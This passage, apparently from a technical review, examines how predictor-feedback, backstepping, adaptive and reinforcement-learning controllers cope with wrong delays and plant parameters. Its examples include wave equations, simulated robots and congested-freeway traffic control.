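| Assumed delay | Constant error tolerated (sufficient bound) | As a share of the delay | Fluctuating error tolerated (sufficient bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.39 s | 156% | 0.22 s |
| 0.5 s | 0.30 s | 61% | 0.16 s |
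| 0.9 s | 0.20 s | 23% | 0.11 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.11 s | 7% | 0.057 s |
| 3 s | 0.025 s | 0.8% | 0.013 s |

In Karafyllis and Krstic's example, the bound for fluctuating delays is about half the exact limit for constant errors. They do not know whether rapid changes in the delay do more harm or whether their method of proof gives too low a bound.

A designer can increase the tolerance a little by lowering the gain. With $k = 1.1$, the bound at 1.5 seconds rises from 0.11 to 0.20 seconds, but deviations then shrink at a rate of 0.1 per second instead of 1. No stabilizing gain can raise the bound above 0.22 seconds.

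The exponential shrinkage comes from the plant's instability. For the valve-controlled flow process, which is stable by itself, the same formula with a gain of 5 gives 8.3 seconds, more than three times the actual delay.

### Wrong plant parameters

The same method works for errors in the plant when the delay is right. Suppose the actuator is really $b$ times as strong as the designer assumed. The characteristic equation becomes

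$$s - a + k + (b-1)\,k\,e^{aD}e^{-sD} = 0.$$

Without a delay, the example plant is stable for any $b$ above 0.5. With a delay of 1.5 seconds and a predictor, it is stable only for $b$ between 0.89 and 1.20, so an actuator 12% weaker than assumed makes the state grow without bound. The delay-free loop tolerates a growth rate $a$ of up to 2, but the loop with the predictor becomes unstable above 1.13. Each limit assumes that only one parameter is wrong and that the controller measures the state directly. Adding an estimator can narrow the stable ranges further.

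For plants with several states, an exact predictor removes the delay from the transformed loop. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) shows that a mismatch in the plant matrices reintroduces a delay. The effect is negligible if the mismatch is small enough.

### What holds in general

Krstic (2008), in *Lyapunov Tools for Predictor Feedbacks for Delay Systems*, proved that every linear plant with a stabilizing predictor stays exponentially stable in closed loop if the delay error, positive or negative, is small enough. The proof reuses the Lyapunov function for the plant and the commands in transit. When the delay is wrong, the error $w$ in each newly issued command is no longer zero, but it is at most a small multiple of the state and the commands in transit. With the correct delay, the Lyapunov function falls at a rate proportional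 to those quantities, so a small enough delay error cannot stop it from falling.

Overestimating the delay made the proof harder, because the controller then stores commands that the plant has already received. Krstic therefore conjectured that overestimates are also more dangerous in practice, and suggested designing for the lower end of the expected range. The one-state example gives that advice little support, since the limits are nearly equal, at 0.1158 seconds for a delay longer than assumed and 0.1156 seconds for a shorter one. *Robustness of Nonlinear Predictor Feedback Laws to Time- and State-Dependent Delay Perturbations* (2012) extends the result to nonlinear plants if the delay error and its rate of change are both small.

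The limit on model error can be quite restrictive. *Stabilization of Linear Switched Systems with Long Constant Input Delay* (2025) studies a plant that switches between several sets of parameters. Future switches are unknown, so the controller predicts with an average model. The theorem requires the parameter sets to be close together and the switches to be far enough apart in time. The permitted difference between the sets again shrinks exponentially with the delay.

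Error in an approximate predictor reduces how much model error the controller can tolerate. In *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems with Time-Varying Input and Measurement Delays* (2026), a neural network estimates how far ahead to predict, and the stability proof requires the network's error to stay below the loop's robustness margin. A guarantee for a simplified predictor may not cover model errors. *Reduced-order Smith predictor for state feedback control with guaranteed stability* (2025) proves stability for a known delay and leaves errors in the plant matrices and the delay to future work.

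### Plants with no delay margin

For some plants the tolerable delay error is zero. Water in a canal and vibrations in a drill string travel as waves in both directions and reflect at the ends. Let $\rho$ be the strength of the reflection at the end where the controller acts, $q$ the strength at the far end, and $\tau$ the time a wave needs for a round trip. In the simplest case that Auriol, Aarsnes and colleagues (2017), in *Delay-robust control design for two heterodirectional linear coupled hyperbolic PDEs*, consider, the wave $v$ leaving the controlled end obeys

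$$v(t) = \rho q\,v(t-\tau) + U(t).$$

The standard backstepping design measures the returning wave and cancels its reflection completely, with $U(t) = -\rho q\,v(t-\tau)$. Every wave then disappears within one round trip, and no controller could remove it sooner. But if the command takes effect $\delta$ seconds late, the equation becomes

$$v(t) = \rho q\,v(t-\tau) - \rho q\,v(t-\tau-\delta).$$

For a slow ripple, the two terms on the right still nearly cancel. For a ripple with a period of $2\delta$, the correction arrives half a cycle late, so the terms add up and the ripple comes back $2|\rho q|$ times as large. The ripple therefore grows if $|\rho q|$ is more than one half. Making $\delta$ smaller only moves the problem to a higher frequency. The one-state plant avoids this problem because it hardly responds to fast ripples, but these equations return ripples of every frequency equally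 strongly.

Auriol and colleagues prove that the same thresholds apply when the two waves also influence each other along the way:

- If $|\rho q|$ is below one half, full cancellation can survive a small delay.
- Between one half and one, full cancellation makes the loop unstable for any delay, however short, but other controllers can tolerate a small one.
- Above one, no controller at all can stabilize the plant with any tolerance for delay.

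For the middle range, they propose cancelling only part of the reflection. The controller applies $U(t) = -Kq\,v(t-\tau)$ plus terms that remove the coupling between the waves, with $|K|$ less than $(1-|\rho q|)/|q|$. In their simulation, $\rho$ is 0.85, $q$ is 1 and a round trip takes 2 seconds. Full cancellation brought the waves to rest in finite time without delay, but was unstable with a delay of 0.01 seconds. With $K = 0.1$, the loop was stable at delays of both 0.01 and 0.1 seconds.

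Even in the worst case, a ripple returns at most $0.85+0.1 = 0.95$ times as large, so it dies out, though more slowly than with full cancellation. Without a delay, it returns 0.75 times as large, so reducing it to 1% of its size takes 16 round trips, or 32 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for full cancellation.

The equations give a margin of exactly zero. Auriol and colleagues point out that real plants have some damping, which may give them a small margin, but they expect it to be too small for full cancellation to be usable. They cite practitioners who found that completely cancelling the reflection in a drill string could make the string unstable.

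The other remedy is a low-pass filter, which removes fast ripples from the command. *On hyperbolic PDEs, filtered feedback control laws, and fractal-like stability crossing curves* (Michiels, Bribiesca-Argomedo and Auriol, 2026) shows when this works and how to choose the filter's time constant $T$. A short $T$ preserves the performance of the original design but tolerates little mismatch, and the tolerance falls to zero as $T$ does. A longer $T$ allows more mismatch, but if $T$ is too long, the filter itself may destabilize the loop.

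### Adapting while the controller runs

If the parameters are too uncertain for a fixed controller, the controller can estimate them as it goes. The plant $\dot x = \theta x + u$, with no delay and an unknown $\theta$, is enough to show the idea. The controller keeps an estimate $\hat\theta$ and applies $u = -(\hat\theta + c)x$, where $c$ is the decay rate the designer wants. Take the Lyapunov function

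$$V = x^2 + \frac{(\theta-\hat\theta)^2}{\gamma}.$$

Its rate of change contains an unknown term, $2(\theta-\hat\theta)x^2$, which could be positive. If the controller updates its estimate $\hat\theta$ at the rate $\gamma x^2$, the second part of $V$ cancels the unknown term. This leaves $\dot V = -2cx^2$, so $x$ goes to zero whatever the value of $\theta$.

Adaptive backstepping repeats this construction along a chain of variables. According to Vernade and colleagues, it covers broad classes of nonlinear plants with parametric uncertainty of unlimited size. That is a much stronger result than tolerance of a 12% error, but it has several costs:

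- The designer has to know the form of the equations, so that only the parameter values are missing. The classical adaptive methods also assume that some setting of the controller's gains would produce the desired behaviour exactly.
- Disturbances can make the estimates drift. In the example, $\hat\theta$ can only rise, and a steady disturbance that keeps $x$ away from zero makes it rise forever. The gain rises with it, until a delay too short to matter at first destabilizes the loop. Engineers prevent this by pulling the estimate back toward a default value (*leakage*) or confining it to a preset range (*projection*). Vernade and colleagues note that both may leave a residual error whose size depends on unknown quantities.
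- The estimates need not converge to the true values. Finding those usually requires the controller to keep disturbing the plant, which conflicts with holding it steady.

An unknown delay is harder to adapt to than an unknown $\theta$ because it does not enter the equations as a simple factor. In *Delay-Adaptive Predictor Feedback for Systems With Unknown Long Actuator Delay*, Bresch-Pietri and Krstic use a predictor with an adjustable delay estimate $\hat D$, which they update by a rule derived from a Lyapunov function. The designer must supply upper and lower bounds on the delay. Stability is only local, so the initial state, the commands in transit and the initial delay error must all be small enough. An earlier version worked from any starting point but required measuring the commands in transit.

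Their simulation uses a one-state plant inspired by the unstable X-29 aircraft, with $a = 0.5$, $k = 1.5$ and a true delay of 1 second. The state settles to zero, but the delay estimate stays between 1.20 and 1.27 seconds and never approaches the true value. By the formula above, a fixed predictor using any estimate in that range would tolerate an error of at least 0.35 seconds, so it would have been stable too. The example is therefore weak evidence for the benefit of adapting.

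Later designs fit the delay to a batch of recorded data by least squares. *Data-Driven Safe Output Regulation of Strict-Feedback Linear Systems with Input Delay* cites one that identifies the delay exactly in finite time, although noisy data would presumably leave some error. *Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (Bhan, Krstic and Shi, 2025) combines delay adaptation with a neural network that approximates the predictor, so the loop contains errors from both the network and the delay estimate.

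### One fixed controller for a range of plants

Robust design skips estimation and looks for a single controller that works for every plant in a given set. *Robust Data-Driven Output Feedback for Systems With Unknown Input Delays* (2026) uses the set of all models compatible with recorded data. For a known delay, it gives an exact test of whether one gain and one quadratic Lyapunov function work for the whole set. This is stricter than requiring each model to be stable separately, so the method may reject a set of plants that some fixed gain would stabilize, but the proof also covers parameters that vary over time within the set.

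Another option is to keep the predictor and prove that the system stays stable when its parameters jump at random. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Stabilization of Linear Markov-Jumping Hyperbolic PDEs with Boundary Input Delay* for a pair of wave equations with a delayed command. They design a delay-compensating backstepping controller for one fixed set of parameters and prove stability if the real parameters stay close to that set, a condition they describe as conservative. The condition matters because backstepping has failed in simulation when a traffic parameter varied at random.

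Krstic gives a milder modification that passes the predictor's command through a low-pass filter. If the filter is fast enough, the loop is stable and bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. The filtered controller is also optimal for an objective that penalizes rapid changes in the command. Krstic warns, however, that it lacks the infinite gain margin that optimal controllers for delay-free plants often have.

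### Reduced-order backstepping against PID

In an October 2026 experiment, Asadi and Sharma compared their reduced-order backstepping controller with *computed-torque PID*, a common industrial method. Their controller compensates explicitly for the delay, which it replaces with a few polynomial modes. The PID controller makes no allowance for the delay. It uses the plant's equations to cancel inertia and gravity, then corrects the remaining error in proportion to its present value, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

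The plant was a simulated single joint with gravity, following a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.25 and a frequency of 0.55 radians per second. Each run lasted 10 seconds, a little less than one cycle. Asadi and Sharma first tested the polynomial approximation alone, at delays of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.30 seconds and with 1 to 10 modes. The error fell quickly as the number of modes rose to about four, and hardly at all after that.

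They then ran both controllers on the plant with its true delay. At short delays both tracked the target acceptably, the backstepping controller more closely. As the delay increased, the PID controller began to oscillate, and at the longest delays its oscillations grew significantly. The backstepping controller stayed bounded throughout. The stability proof covers only the approximate delay, so these runs provide some evidence about behavior under the true delay.

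The paper plots the comparison as curves without giving error values, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It also gives no gains for either controller, and the delay at which a PID controller starts to oscillate depends on its gains. Most importantly, the backstepping controller had the exact delay and plant equations in every run, so the experiment measures the value of knowing the delay. Asadi and Sharma leave unknown delays and hardware tests to future work.

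## How does a reinforcement-learning controller deal with delay and uncertain parameters?

Unlike Asadi and Sharma's backstepping controller, a learned controller starts without the exact delay or the plant's equations. It must learn the effects of both from experience, and its ability to do this depends first on what it observes.

### Why the current measurement is not enough

Algorithms such as DDPG and PPO assume that the plant is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current observation and command. The critic relies on this *Markov property* when it assigns a single value to each pair of observation and command.

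If commands take $d$ steps to arrive, the next state depends on the present state $s_t$ and on the old command $a_{t-d}$, which the measurement doesn't include. For the unstable plant $\dot X = X + U(t-1.5)$ from the earlier example, the right command at a state of 1.65 is −5.44 if the corrections from the first half second are still in transit, and −14.8 if no commands are. A policy that observes only $X$ must respond the same way in both situations, so it will be wrong in at least one of them no matter how much it is trained.

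### The augmented state

The obvious remedy is to add the missing commands to the observation. The *augmented state* for an input delay of $d$ steps is

$$x_t = (s_t,\ a_{t-1},\ a_{t-2},\ \dots,\ a_{t-d}).$$

At each step, the oldest command acts on the plant, the others move up one place and the new command joins the list. The augmented state and the new command therefore determine the probabilities of the next augmented state, which restores the Markov property. If the delay is in the measurement instead, the augmented state consists of the last measured state $s_{t-d}$ and the same $d$ commands.

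Purves and Liò (2026), in *CALF*, credit this construction to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, who showed in 2003 that it turns a problem with a fixed delay into an ordinary decision process. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) points out that an optimal policy for the augmented problem is also optimal for the delayed one. Standard training algorithms can then run unchanged.

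The augmented state contains exactly the information that predictor feedback uses. For the unstable plant with a time step of 0.1 seconds, the predictor law becomes

$$U_t = -2\,\big[\,4.48\,X_t + 0.105\,U_{t-1} + \dots + 0.43\,U_{t-15}\,\big],$$

with weights that grow steadily from the newest command to the oldest. A good policy therefore exists, and it is just a weighted sum of 16 numbers. The designer of a model-based controller calculates the weights from the plant's growth rate and the delay. A network has to find them, or something equivalent, by trial and error.

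That search gets harder as the list of past commands grows. At time steps of 0.1 seconds, a 4-second delay like the one on Qi and colleagues' freeway means 40 past commands per actuator. Even if each command could take only three values, there would be about $10^{19}$ lists for every state of the plant. Purves and Liò cite a proof that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. A designer can shorten the list by using longer time steps. Steps of one second need only four past commands, but the controller can then correct the plant only once a second.

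For short delays, the augmented state can work well on real hardware. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Action* (2025), vortices shed from a cylinder in a flow shake it about twice a second, and a motor rotates the cylinder to suppress the vibration. The controller issues a command every 100 milliseconds, and the motor needs about 200 milliseconds to reach full speed. A policy that observed only the cylinder's displacement and velocity learned to rotate it slowly and suppressed about 80% of the vibration. With the last two commands added to the observation, the policy learned to rotate it at more than 2.5 times its natural frequency and suppressed over 95%. A fixed sinusoidal rotation at a high enough frequency also suppressed nearly all of the vibration, so the added commands helped the policy find a known solution that it had otherwise missed.

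Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, tested longer observation delays on simulated robots. They used the training algorithm *soft actor-critic* (SAC), which resembles DDPG but also rewards the policy for keeping its commands varied. The scores below are averages over a million training steps, so they reflect learning speed as well as the final result. Without a delay, SAC scored 964 on the pendulum and 8,608 on the running robot.

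| Policy | Pendulum, 5 / 10 / 20 steps | Running robot, 5 / 10 / 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | 32 / 21 / 24 | −276 / −281 / −262 |
| Augmented state | 936 / 932 / 341 | 2,131 / 946 / 111 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 950 / 937 / 637 | 5,226 / 4,551 / 4,089 |

On the pendulum, augmenting the state recovers nearly all of the score when the delay is 10 steps, but only about a third when it is 20 steps, half as many as in the freeway example. On the running robot, a controller with the augmented state loses three quarters of the score at a delay of 5 steps.

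Lee and colleagues' own method relies on delayed measurements still being accurate. Once a measurement arrives, the computer can pair it with the command given when it was taken, and so reconstruct a record without delay. The method trains one policy on these records, which need no list of past commands, and trains a second policy, which acts under delay, to match the first one's commands. The match is exact only if the plant responds to commands without randomness. When Lee and colleagues added random errors to the commands, with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest command, scores at a delay of 10 steps fell to between 65% and 84% of their level without the errors.

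### Recurrent memory

The designer must choose the length of an explicit list. A *recurrent* network instead keeps an internal state $h_t$, which it updates at every step from the previous state, the new observation and the last command. The policy acts on $h_t$. Training determines what the network stores, so in principle it can handle a delay of unspecified length.

This makes training harder. Alves Neto notes that the algorithm must process whole sequences in order, which takes more memory and computation, and that the training signal fades or becomes noisy when a reward depends on something far in the past. With a replay buffer, the result can also depend heavily on where the algorithm cuts the sequences and how it sets the internal state at the start of each piece.

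In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) compared four kinds of network on a $300 walking robot whose motors respond 76 milliseconds late. They trained all four with PPO in simulation, using the same rewards and settings. Only the LSTM, a recurrent network, learned a stable gait directly. A feedforward network succeeded after training in stages, with the delay and penalties gradually increased, much as Siraskar's valve controller had. A simpler recurrent network and a transformer, which looks back over past observations, both failed within the training budget, so having a memory was not sufficient.

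The comparison omits an important case, a feedforward network that observes the full augmented state. The observations included only the latest command to each joint, but a delay of 76 milliseconds spans about four commands at the simulator's 50 steps per second. The feedforward network might have done better if it had also observed the earlier commands.

Weddington and colleagues also tested the two successful policies with joint measurements delayed by a further 320 milliseconds. The LSTM kept its rhythm and amplitude, while the feedforward network's movements shrank to about a third of the LSTM's. The test fed simulated observations to the policies offline, so it could not show whether badly timed commands would make a robot fall. The delay had little effect on the LSTM because it generated its walking rhythm internally and hardly needed the joint measurements. On the real robot, only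 6 of its 60 inputs came from sensors, and those reported the body's rotation and tilt. Relying so little on feedback can work for a steady gait, but not for a plant like $\dot X = X + U$, where the controller must respond to the measured deviation to keep it from growing.

### Learning to predict the current state

A third approach uses predictor feedback with a learned model in place of the plant's equations. The computer starts from the last measured state, runs the model forward through the commands in transit, and passes the predicted state to the policy. The policy's input stays small because it doesn't include a list of those commands, but the model's errors enter the predicted state.

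If the model predicts one step at a time, each error affects all later predictions. Suppose that the model is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ per step, and that the plant can magnify a difference between two states by a factor of up to $L$ per step. The error after $d$ steps is then at most

$$\left(1 + L + \dots + L^{d-1}\right)\epsilon = \frac{L^d - 1}{L - 1}\,\epsilon.$$

For the unstable plant with steps of 0.1 seconds, $L$ is 1.105. The bound on the prediction error is $33\epsilon$ for a delay of 1.5 seconds and about $180\epsilon$ for 3 seconds. If $L$ is below 1, the error never exceeds $\epsilon/(1-L)$, however long the delay. Learned prediction, like predictor feedback based on equations, is therefore weak on unstable plants with long delays.

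*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) proposes a transformer that predicts all the missing states at once, so that no prediction builds on another. On a simulated walking robot with observation delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps, it scored 0.99, 0.64 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without delay. SAC with an augmented state scored 0.44, 0.10 and 0.06, and one method that predicts step by step scored 0.13, 0.02 and 0.02. On a hopping robot with a delay of 32 steps, however, the transformer scored 0.68, below the 0.89 of a refined augmented-state method.

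The paper's theory shows that direct prediction gives a better performance guarantee if its error is below the compounded error of the step-by-step method. The evidence that its error is lower comes from experiments, not from the theory.

The predictor also had the advantage of learning beforehand from recordings without delay, which the augmented-state methods did not use. When it had to learn during the delayed task instead, its scores at a delay of 32 steps fell to about 0.1 on all three robots tested. Computing time is less of a problem, since the transformer needs about 4 milliseconds per decision at any delay, while the step-by-step methods take 15 to 27 milliseconds at a delay of 128 steps.

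Delays that vary at random can also make measurements arrive in the wrong order. When each measurement shows only part of the state, the policy needs several of them, and Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* that simply stacking the latest ones is unreliable. Their method goes through the recent past in order, using the real measurement for each moment where one has arrived and the model's prediction elsewhere. When a late measurement arrives, the method recalculates from the moment that measurement was taken. Policies trained on a wider range of delays did considerably better at shorter delays and lost little performance at longer ones.

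A designer who already has reliable equations could build the predictor from them instead of training one, which would make the controller a hybrid of learned and model-based control.

### Domain randomization

The three methods above give the policy the information it needs about the delay, but they don't make it robust to a plant that differs from the simulator. For that, designers mostly rely on *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator's parameters, delays or noise from episode to episode and trains the policy to maximize its average reward across these variations.

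A small example shows where the robustness comes from. Suppose that the error in some quantity follows $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the actuator, and that the policy is $u = -Kx$. Each step then multiplies the error by $1-bK$. Let the reward be minus the squared error after one step. If the simulator always uses $b=1$, training finds $K=1$, which removes the whole error at once. This policy becomes unstable when $b$ exceeds 2. If the simulator instead draws $b$ evenly from the range 0.5 to 2.5, the best average reward comes from

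$$K = \frac{\text{average of } b}{\text{average of } b^2} = \frac{1.5}{2.58} = 0.58.$$

Randomization has lowered the policy's gain, as a cautious designer would have done by hand. The policy is now stable up to $b = 3.4$, but it leaves 42% of the error after one step when $b = 1$.

The average can also hide a failure inside the training range. If $b$ is 1 in 95% of episodes and 4 in the rest, the best gain is 0.66, and the error grows by 63% per step whenever $b$ is 4. A reward summed over long episodes would penalize this growth much more heavily, but a good average score still doesn't prove that the policy works on every plant it was trained on.

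In practice the ranges are often modest. For racing drones, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies thrust, drag and inertia by 10% either way, mass by 5%, and the delay by up to 40 milliseconds. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varies the delay between 4 and 36 milliseconds, the response to commands by 20% and the drag, which is harder to model, by 50%.

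*GzDRL* (2026) measures the benefit of varying parameters during training, using a simulated drone that balances a pendulum. One policy trained with fixed parameters. For the other, the simulator changed the mass, the inertia and the motors' response times by up to 10% every ten episodes. In 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the fixed-parameter policy scored 440 on average and the randomized one 643, although the randomized policy had scored 7% lower during training. Scores varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 176 and 232 respectively. The test episodes appear to have used the same 10% range as the training, so they don't measure how either policy handles larger errors.

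To study delay, Purves and Liò ran a simulated cart-pole on a small computer and controlled it from a desktop over a real network. The cart has to keep a pole upright, and the maximum score is 500. The degraded Wi-Fi connection delayed messages by an average of 80 milliseconds, with large random variation, and lost 10% of them.

| Conditions in training | Score without network | Score over degraded Wi-Fi |
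|---|---|---|
| No delay | 495 | 92 |
| Constant delay of 50 ms | 482 | 218 |
| Random delay and lost messages | 476 | 378 |

Randomization lowered the policy's score by 4% under ideal conditions and quadrupled it under bad ones. Purves and Liò also conclude that random variation and lost messages do more harm than a constant delay, but their evidence for this is weaker. In a second comparison, training with a constant delay of 50 milliseconds scored 275 instead of 218, and they do not explain the difference. Training with only random variation scored 315 and training with only lost messages scored 308, with a standard deviation between runs of about 50 in each case.

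Randomizing over too wide a range makes policies overly cautious, according to *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026). Randomization can also make training slow down or fail. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) found it hard to train a humanoid robot with random delays in all the simulated environments. Training was faster with a constant one-step delay in half of them, and this was enough to stop the real robot from jittering.

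There is also little theory for predicting how well a randomized policy will perform on the real plant. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports that all the bounds its authors know of assume a finite set of commands, whereas most physical controllers use a continuous range.

### Training on one parameter value or on many

To handle an uncertain parameter, the designer can use a single compromise policy, give the policy the parameter's value as an input, or use a recurrent network that can infer the value from how the plant responds. Supplying the value requires measuring the parameter while the controller is running.

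In *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations*, a review with two worked examples, Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026) tested supplying the parameter's value to the controller. Their first example is the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes the instability of flame fronts, among other things, and behaves chaotically without control. The policy reads eight sensors and operates eight actuators, with the goal of bringing the whole system to zero. A parameter $\nu$ sets the strength of an additional fixed wave pattern, and small changes in $\nu$ produce very different behaviour.

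Botteghi and colleagues trained one SAC policy at $\nu=0$ and another on 19 values of $\nu$ between −0.225 and 0.225, then tested both at $\nu=0.216$. Only the second brought the system to its target. They conclude that a policy trained on a single value works only for small variations in $\nu$.

The successful policy had not trained on the value 0.216, but its task was made easier because this value lies between two training values, 0.200 and 0.225, and because the policy received the exact value of $\nu$ as an input. The result therefore doesn't show that the policy would cope with an unknown parameter. The wider training range also had a drawback, as every algorithm scored lower on the varying plant than on the fixed one. Runs that differed only in their random starting point gave different results, so two policies with the same training range can differ in robustness.

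In the second example, Botteghi and colleagues tested policies outside their training conditions. The policies reduce drag on a cylinder in a simulated flow by blowing and sucking air through two jets. How the flow behaves depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, which rises with speed. Policies trained at a Reynolds number of 100, 250 or 500 were each run at the other two values, and none performed acceptably. Those trained at 100 did worst, but those trained at 500 did not control the flow well at the lower values either.

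This seems to contradict an older finding. In *An Optical Control Environment for Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Abuduweili and Liu (2022) trained policies to combine laser pulses in easy, medium and hard simulations. Policies trained in the hard simulation did well in the easier ones, while those trained in the easier simulations got worse in the hard one. Abuduweili and Liu recommend training in harder simulations with more noise and uncertainty.

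The range of training conditions, rather than their difficulty, may explain both results. In the laser simulation, the easy version started near the best setting with steady noise, while the hard version started anywhere with drifting noise, so the hard version included conditions much like the easy ones. A flow at Reynolds number 500, however, doesn't include a flow at 100. This explanation is an inference from the two set-ups, but it suggests that harder training helps only when it also covers a broader range.

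### The unmarked edge of the training range

A learned controller is thus tuned to the conditions in its simulator, but it outputs a command for any input, with no indication of whether that input resembles those conditions. In the example with $b$, we could calculate that a policy trained up to 2.5 would remain stable up to 3.4 because both the plant and the policy were linear. There is usually no such formula for a neural network and a nonlinear plant. The stability limit may lie far outside the training range, or inside it where the training conditions were sparse.

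The same applies to delay. Suppose a policy is trained with a delay of 4 seconds and its input includes a list of the last 40 commands. If the real delay is 5 seconds, the ten oldest commands in transit are missing from the list, and the Markov property fails again. If the real delay is 3 seconds, the list includes every command in transit, but the policy has learned to treat the ten oldest commands on it as still to come when the plant has already received them. Predictor feedback has the same problem when its assumed delay is too long, but for the linear plant in the earlier example, a designer can calculate that the loop tolerates an error of 0.116 seconds.

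A designer can look for a policy's limits by testing it with larger and larger parameter errors and delays until it fails, but there are soon too many combinations to try. Five uncertain parameters with ten values each require 100,000 test conditions, and the policy could still fail at a condition between two of those tested. Ruling out such failures requires a certificate for the trained network.

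## Which controller does better on a congested freeway?

Two simulation studies each compared a PPO policy with a backstepping controller on a congested freeway. Yu, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning versus PDE Backstepping and PI Control for Congested Freeway Traffic*, regulated the flow at the ends of a road, without input delay. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Learning based Control of Congested Freeway Traffic*, adjusted the time gaps of cruise-control cars, with an input delay of 4 seconds. When backstepping had the correct model, it did somewhat better than PPO in the first study and about as well in the second. PPO did better in tests with a wrong or randomly varying parameter, but one of those tests gave PPO an advantage from the start and another is hard to interpret.

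### Stop-and-go waves

A stop-and-go wave can start when one driver in dense traffic brakes slightly. The driver behind reacts late and brakes harder, and so does the next one, until cars further back have to stop. Cars leave the jam at its front while others join at its back, so the jam moves upstream.

The Aw-Rascle-Zhang model, which Qi and colleagues also used, describes these waves through the traffic density $\rho$ and the speed $v$ at each position $x$ and time $t$. Yu and colleagues write it in this form:

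$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t}+\frac{\partial(\rho v)}{\partial x}=0,$$

$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial t}+v\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\right)\big(v-V(\rho)\big)=\frac{V(\rho)-v}{\tau}.$$

The first equation expresses conservation of the number of vehicles. In the second, $V(\rho)$ is the speed drivers settle at for a given density, and the bracket on the left is the rate of change seen from a moving car. The difference between a car's speed and $V(\rho)$ therefore decays with time constant $\tau$, the relaxation time.

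Yu and colleagues assume that the speed $V$ falls linearly with density, from 40 metres per second on an empty road to zero at 160 vehicles per kilometre. At their operating density of 120 vehicles per kilometre, traffic moves at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Small disturbances in density travel downstream with the cars at that speed. Small disturbances in speed travel at $v+\rho V'(\rho)$, which is $10-30=-20$ metres per second, so they move upstream. This happens whenever the density exceeds 80 vehicles per kilometre, which is the model's threshold for congestion. If the flow at the ends of the road is fixed, a wave that reaches one end produces another that travels back, and the oscillation can persist.

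### Ramp metering with the correct density

The first study's road is 500 metres long, and traffic lights on the ramps regulate how many cars enter or leave it. Yu and colleagues compared PPO with three model-based controllers:

- Backstepping sets the flow at the exit, using the density and speed along the whole road. For the linearized equations, it makes the traffic uniform in the time the two kinds of wave need to cross the road, $500/10+500/20=75$ seconds.
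- A proportional controller sets the flow at the entrance and needs only the speed there. It has the same 75-second guarantee.
- A proportional-integral (PI) controller acts at both ends and also responds to accumulated errors. Its guarantee covers stability but gives no finite settling time.

The simulator runs the nonlinear equations, so all three guarantees hold only near the steady state. A fourth controller, which holds the flow constant at both ends, served as a baseline. Yu and colleagues trained separate PPO policies to control the exit, the entrance and both ends. Each policy observed the density and speed everywhere and was penalized for squared deviations from the steady state.

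The traffic started with a 10% wave in density and speed. Over four minutes, backstepping scored −81.7 and the PPO policy at the exit scored −104.9, or 28% worse, where zero would mean no deviation. PPO took about three minutes to settle the traffic, but it had learned a sequence of exit flows very close to backstepping's without using the equations directly.

The policy at the entrance took more than four minutes to settle the traffic and used larger commands than the proportional controller. With control at both ends, PPO settled the traffic faster than the PI controller and used smaller commands. Yu and colleagues note that this last result depends on the PI gains, which were chosen by trial and error.

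They also calculated how much each controller reduced travel time, fuel use and discomfort compared with constant flow. They measured discomfort by adding up the squares of acceleration and of its rate of change.

| Control at | Controller | Travel time | Fuel | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Backstepping | −1.6% | −3.4% | −30.6% |
| Exit | PPO | −1.4% | −3.9% | −48.3% |
| Entrance | Proportional | −1.5% | −2.5% | −37.3% |
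| Entrance | PPO | −1.6% | −3.6% | −47.8% |
| Both ends | PI | −1.5% | −3.3% | −30.1% |
| Both ends | PPO | −1.4% | −4.0% | −47.9% |

PPO did better on fuel and considerably better on comfort in all three arrangements, although its reward included neither. Yu and colleagues suggest that the fuel saving may be a coincidence. A designer could add fuel use to PPO's reward and retrain it, whereas the backstepping design offers no way to include such a goal.

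### An error of five vehicles per kilometre

In the next tests, the model-based controllers still assumed a steady density of 120 vehicles per kilometre, but the actual steady density was 115 or 125. This kind of error is realistic because a freeway's steady density drifts over the day and engineers have to estimate it from imperfect measurements.

With a real density of 115, backstepping scored −3093.3 over eight minutes, and PPO scored −534.3. Backstepping had been the best controller when its assumed density was correct, but it now did worse than all the others, including the constant-flow baseline. Under backstepping, traffic slowed and a jam spread back from the exit to the entrance. With PPO, traffic settled close to its true steady state.

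The steady flows explain the direction of the failure. In this model, traffic at 120 vehicles per kilometre flows at 4,320 vehicles per hour, while traffic at 115 flows at 4,658 because it moves faster. A controller built around the lower flow holds back cars that the road could have discharged. A 4% error in density shifts the target flow by 7%.

The comparison favoured PPO, however. Yu and colleagues had retrained it for this test, drawing each episode's density at random from 115, 120 and 125, the same densities used in the tests. Backstepping was given only an incorrect density. The scoring also put backstepping at a disadvantage, because it measured distance from the true steady state while backstepping was steering toward a different one.

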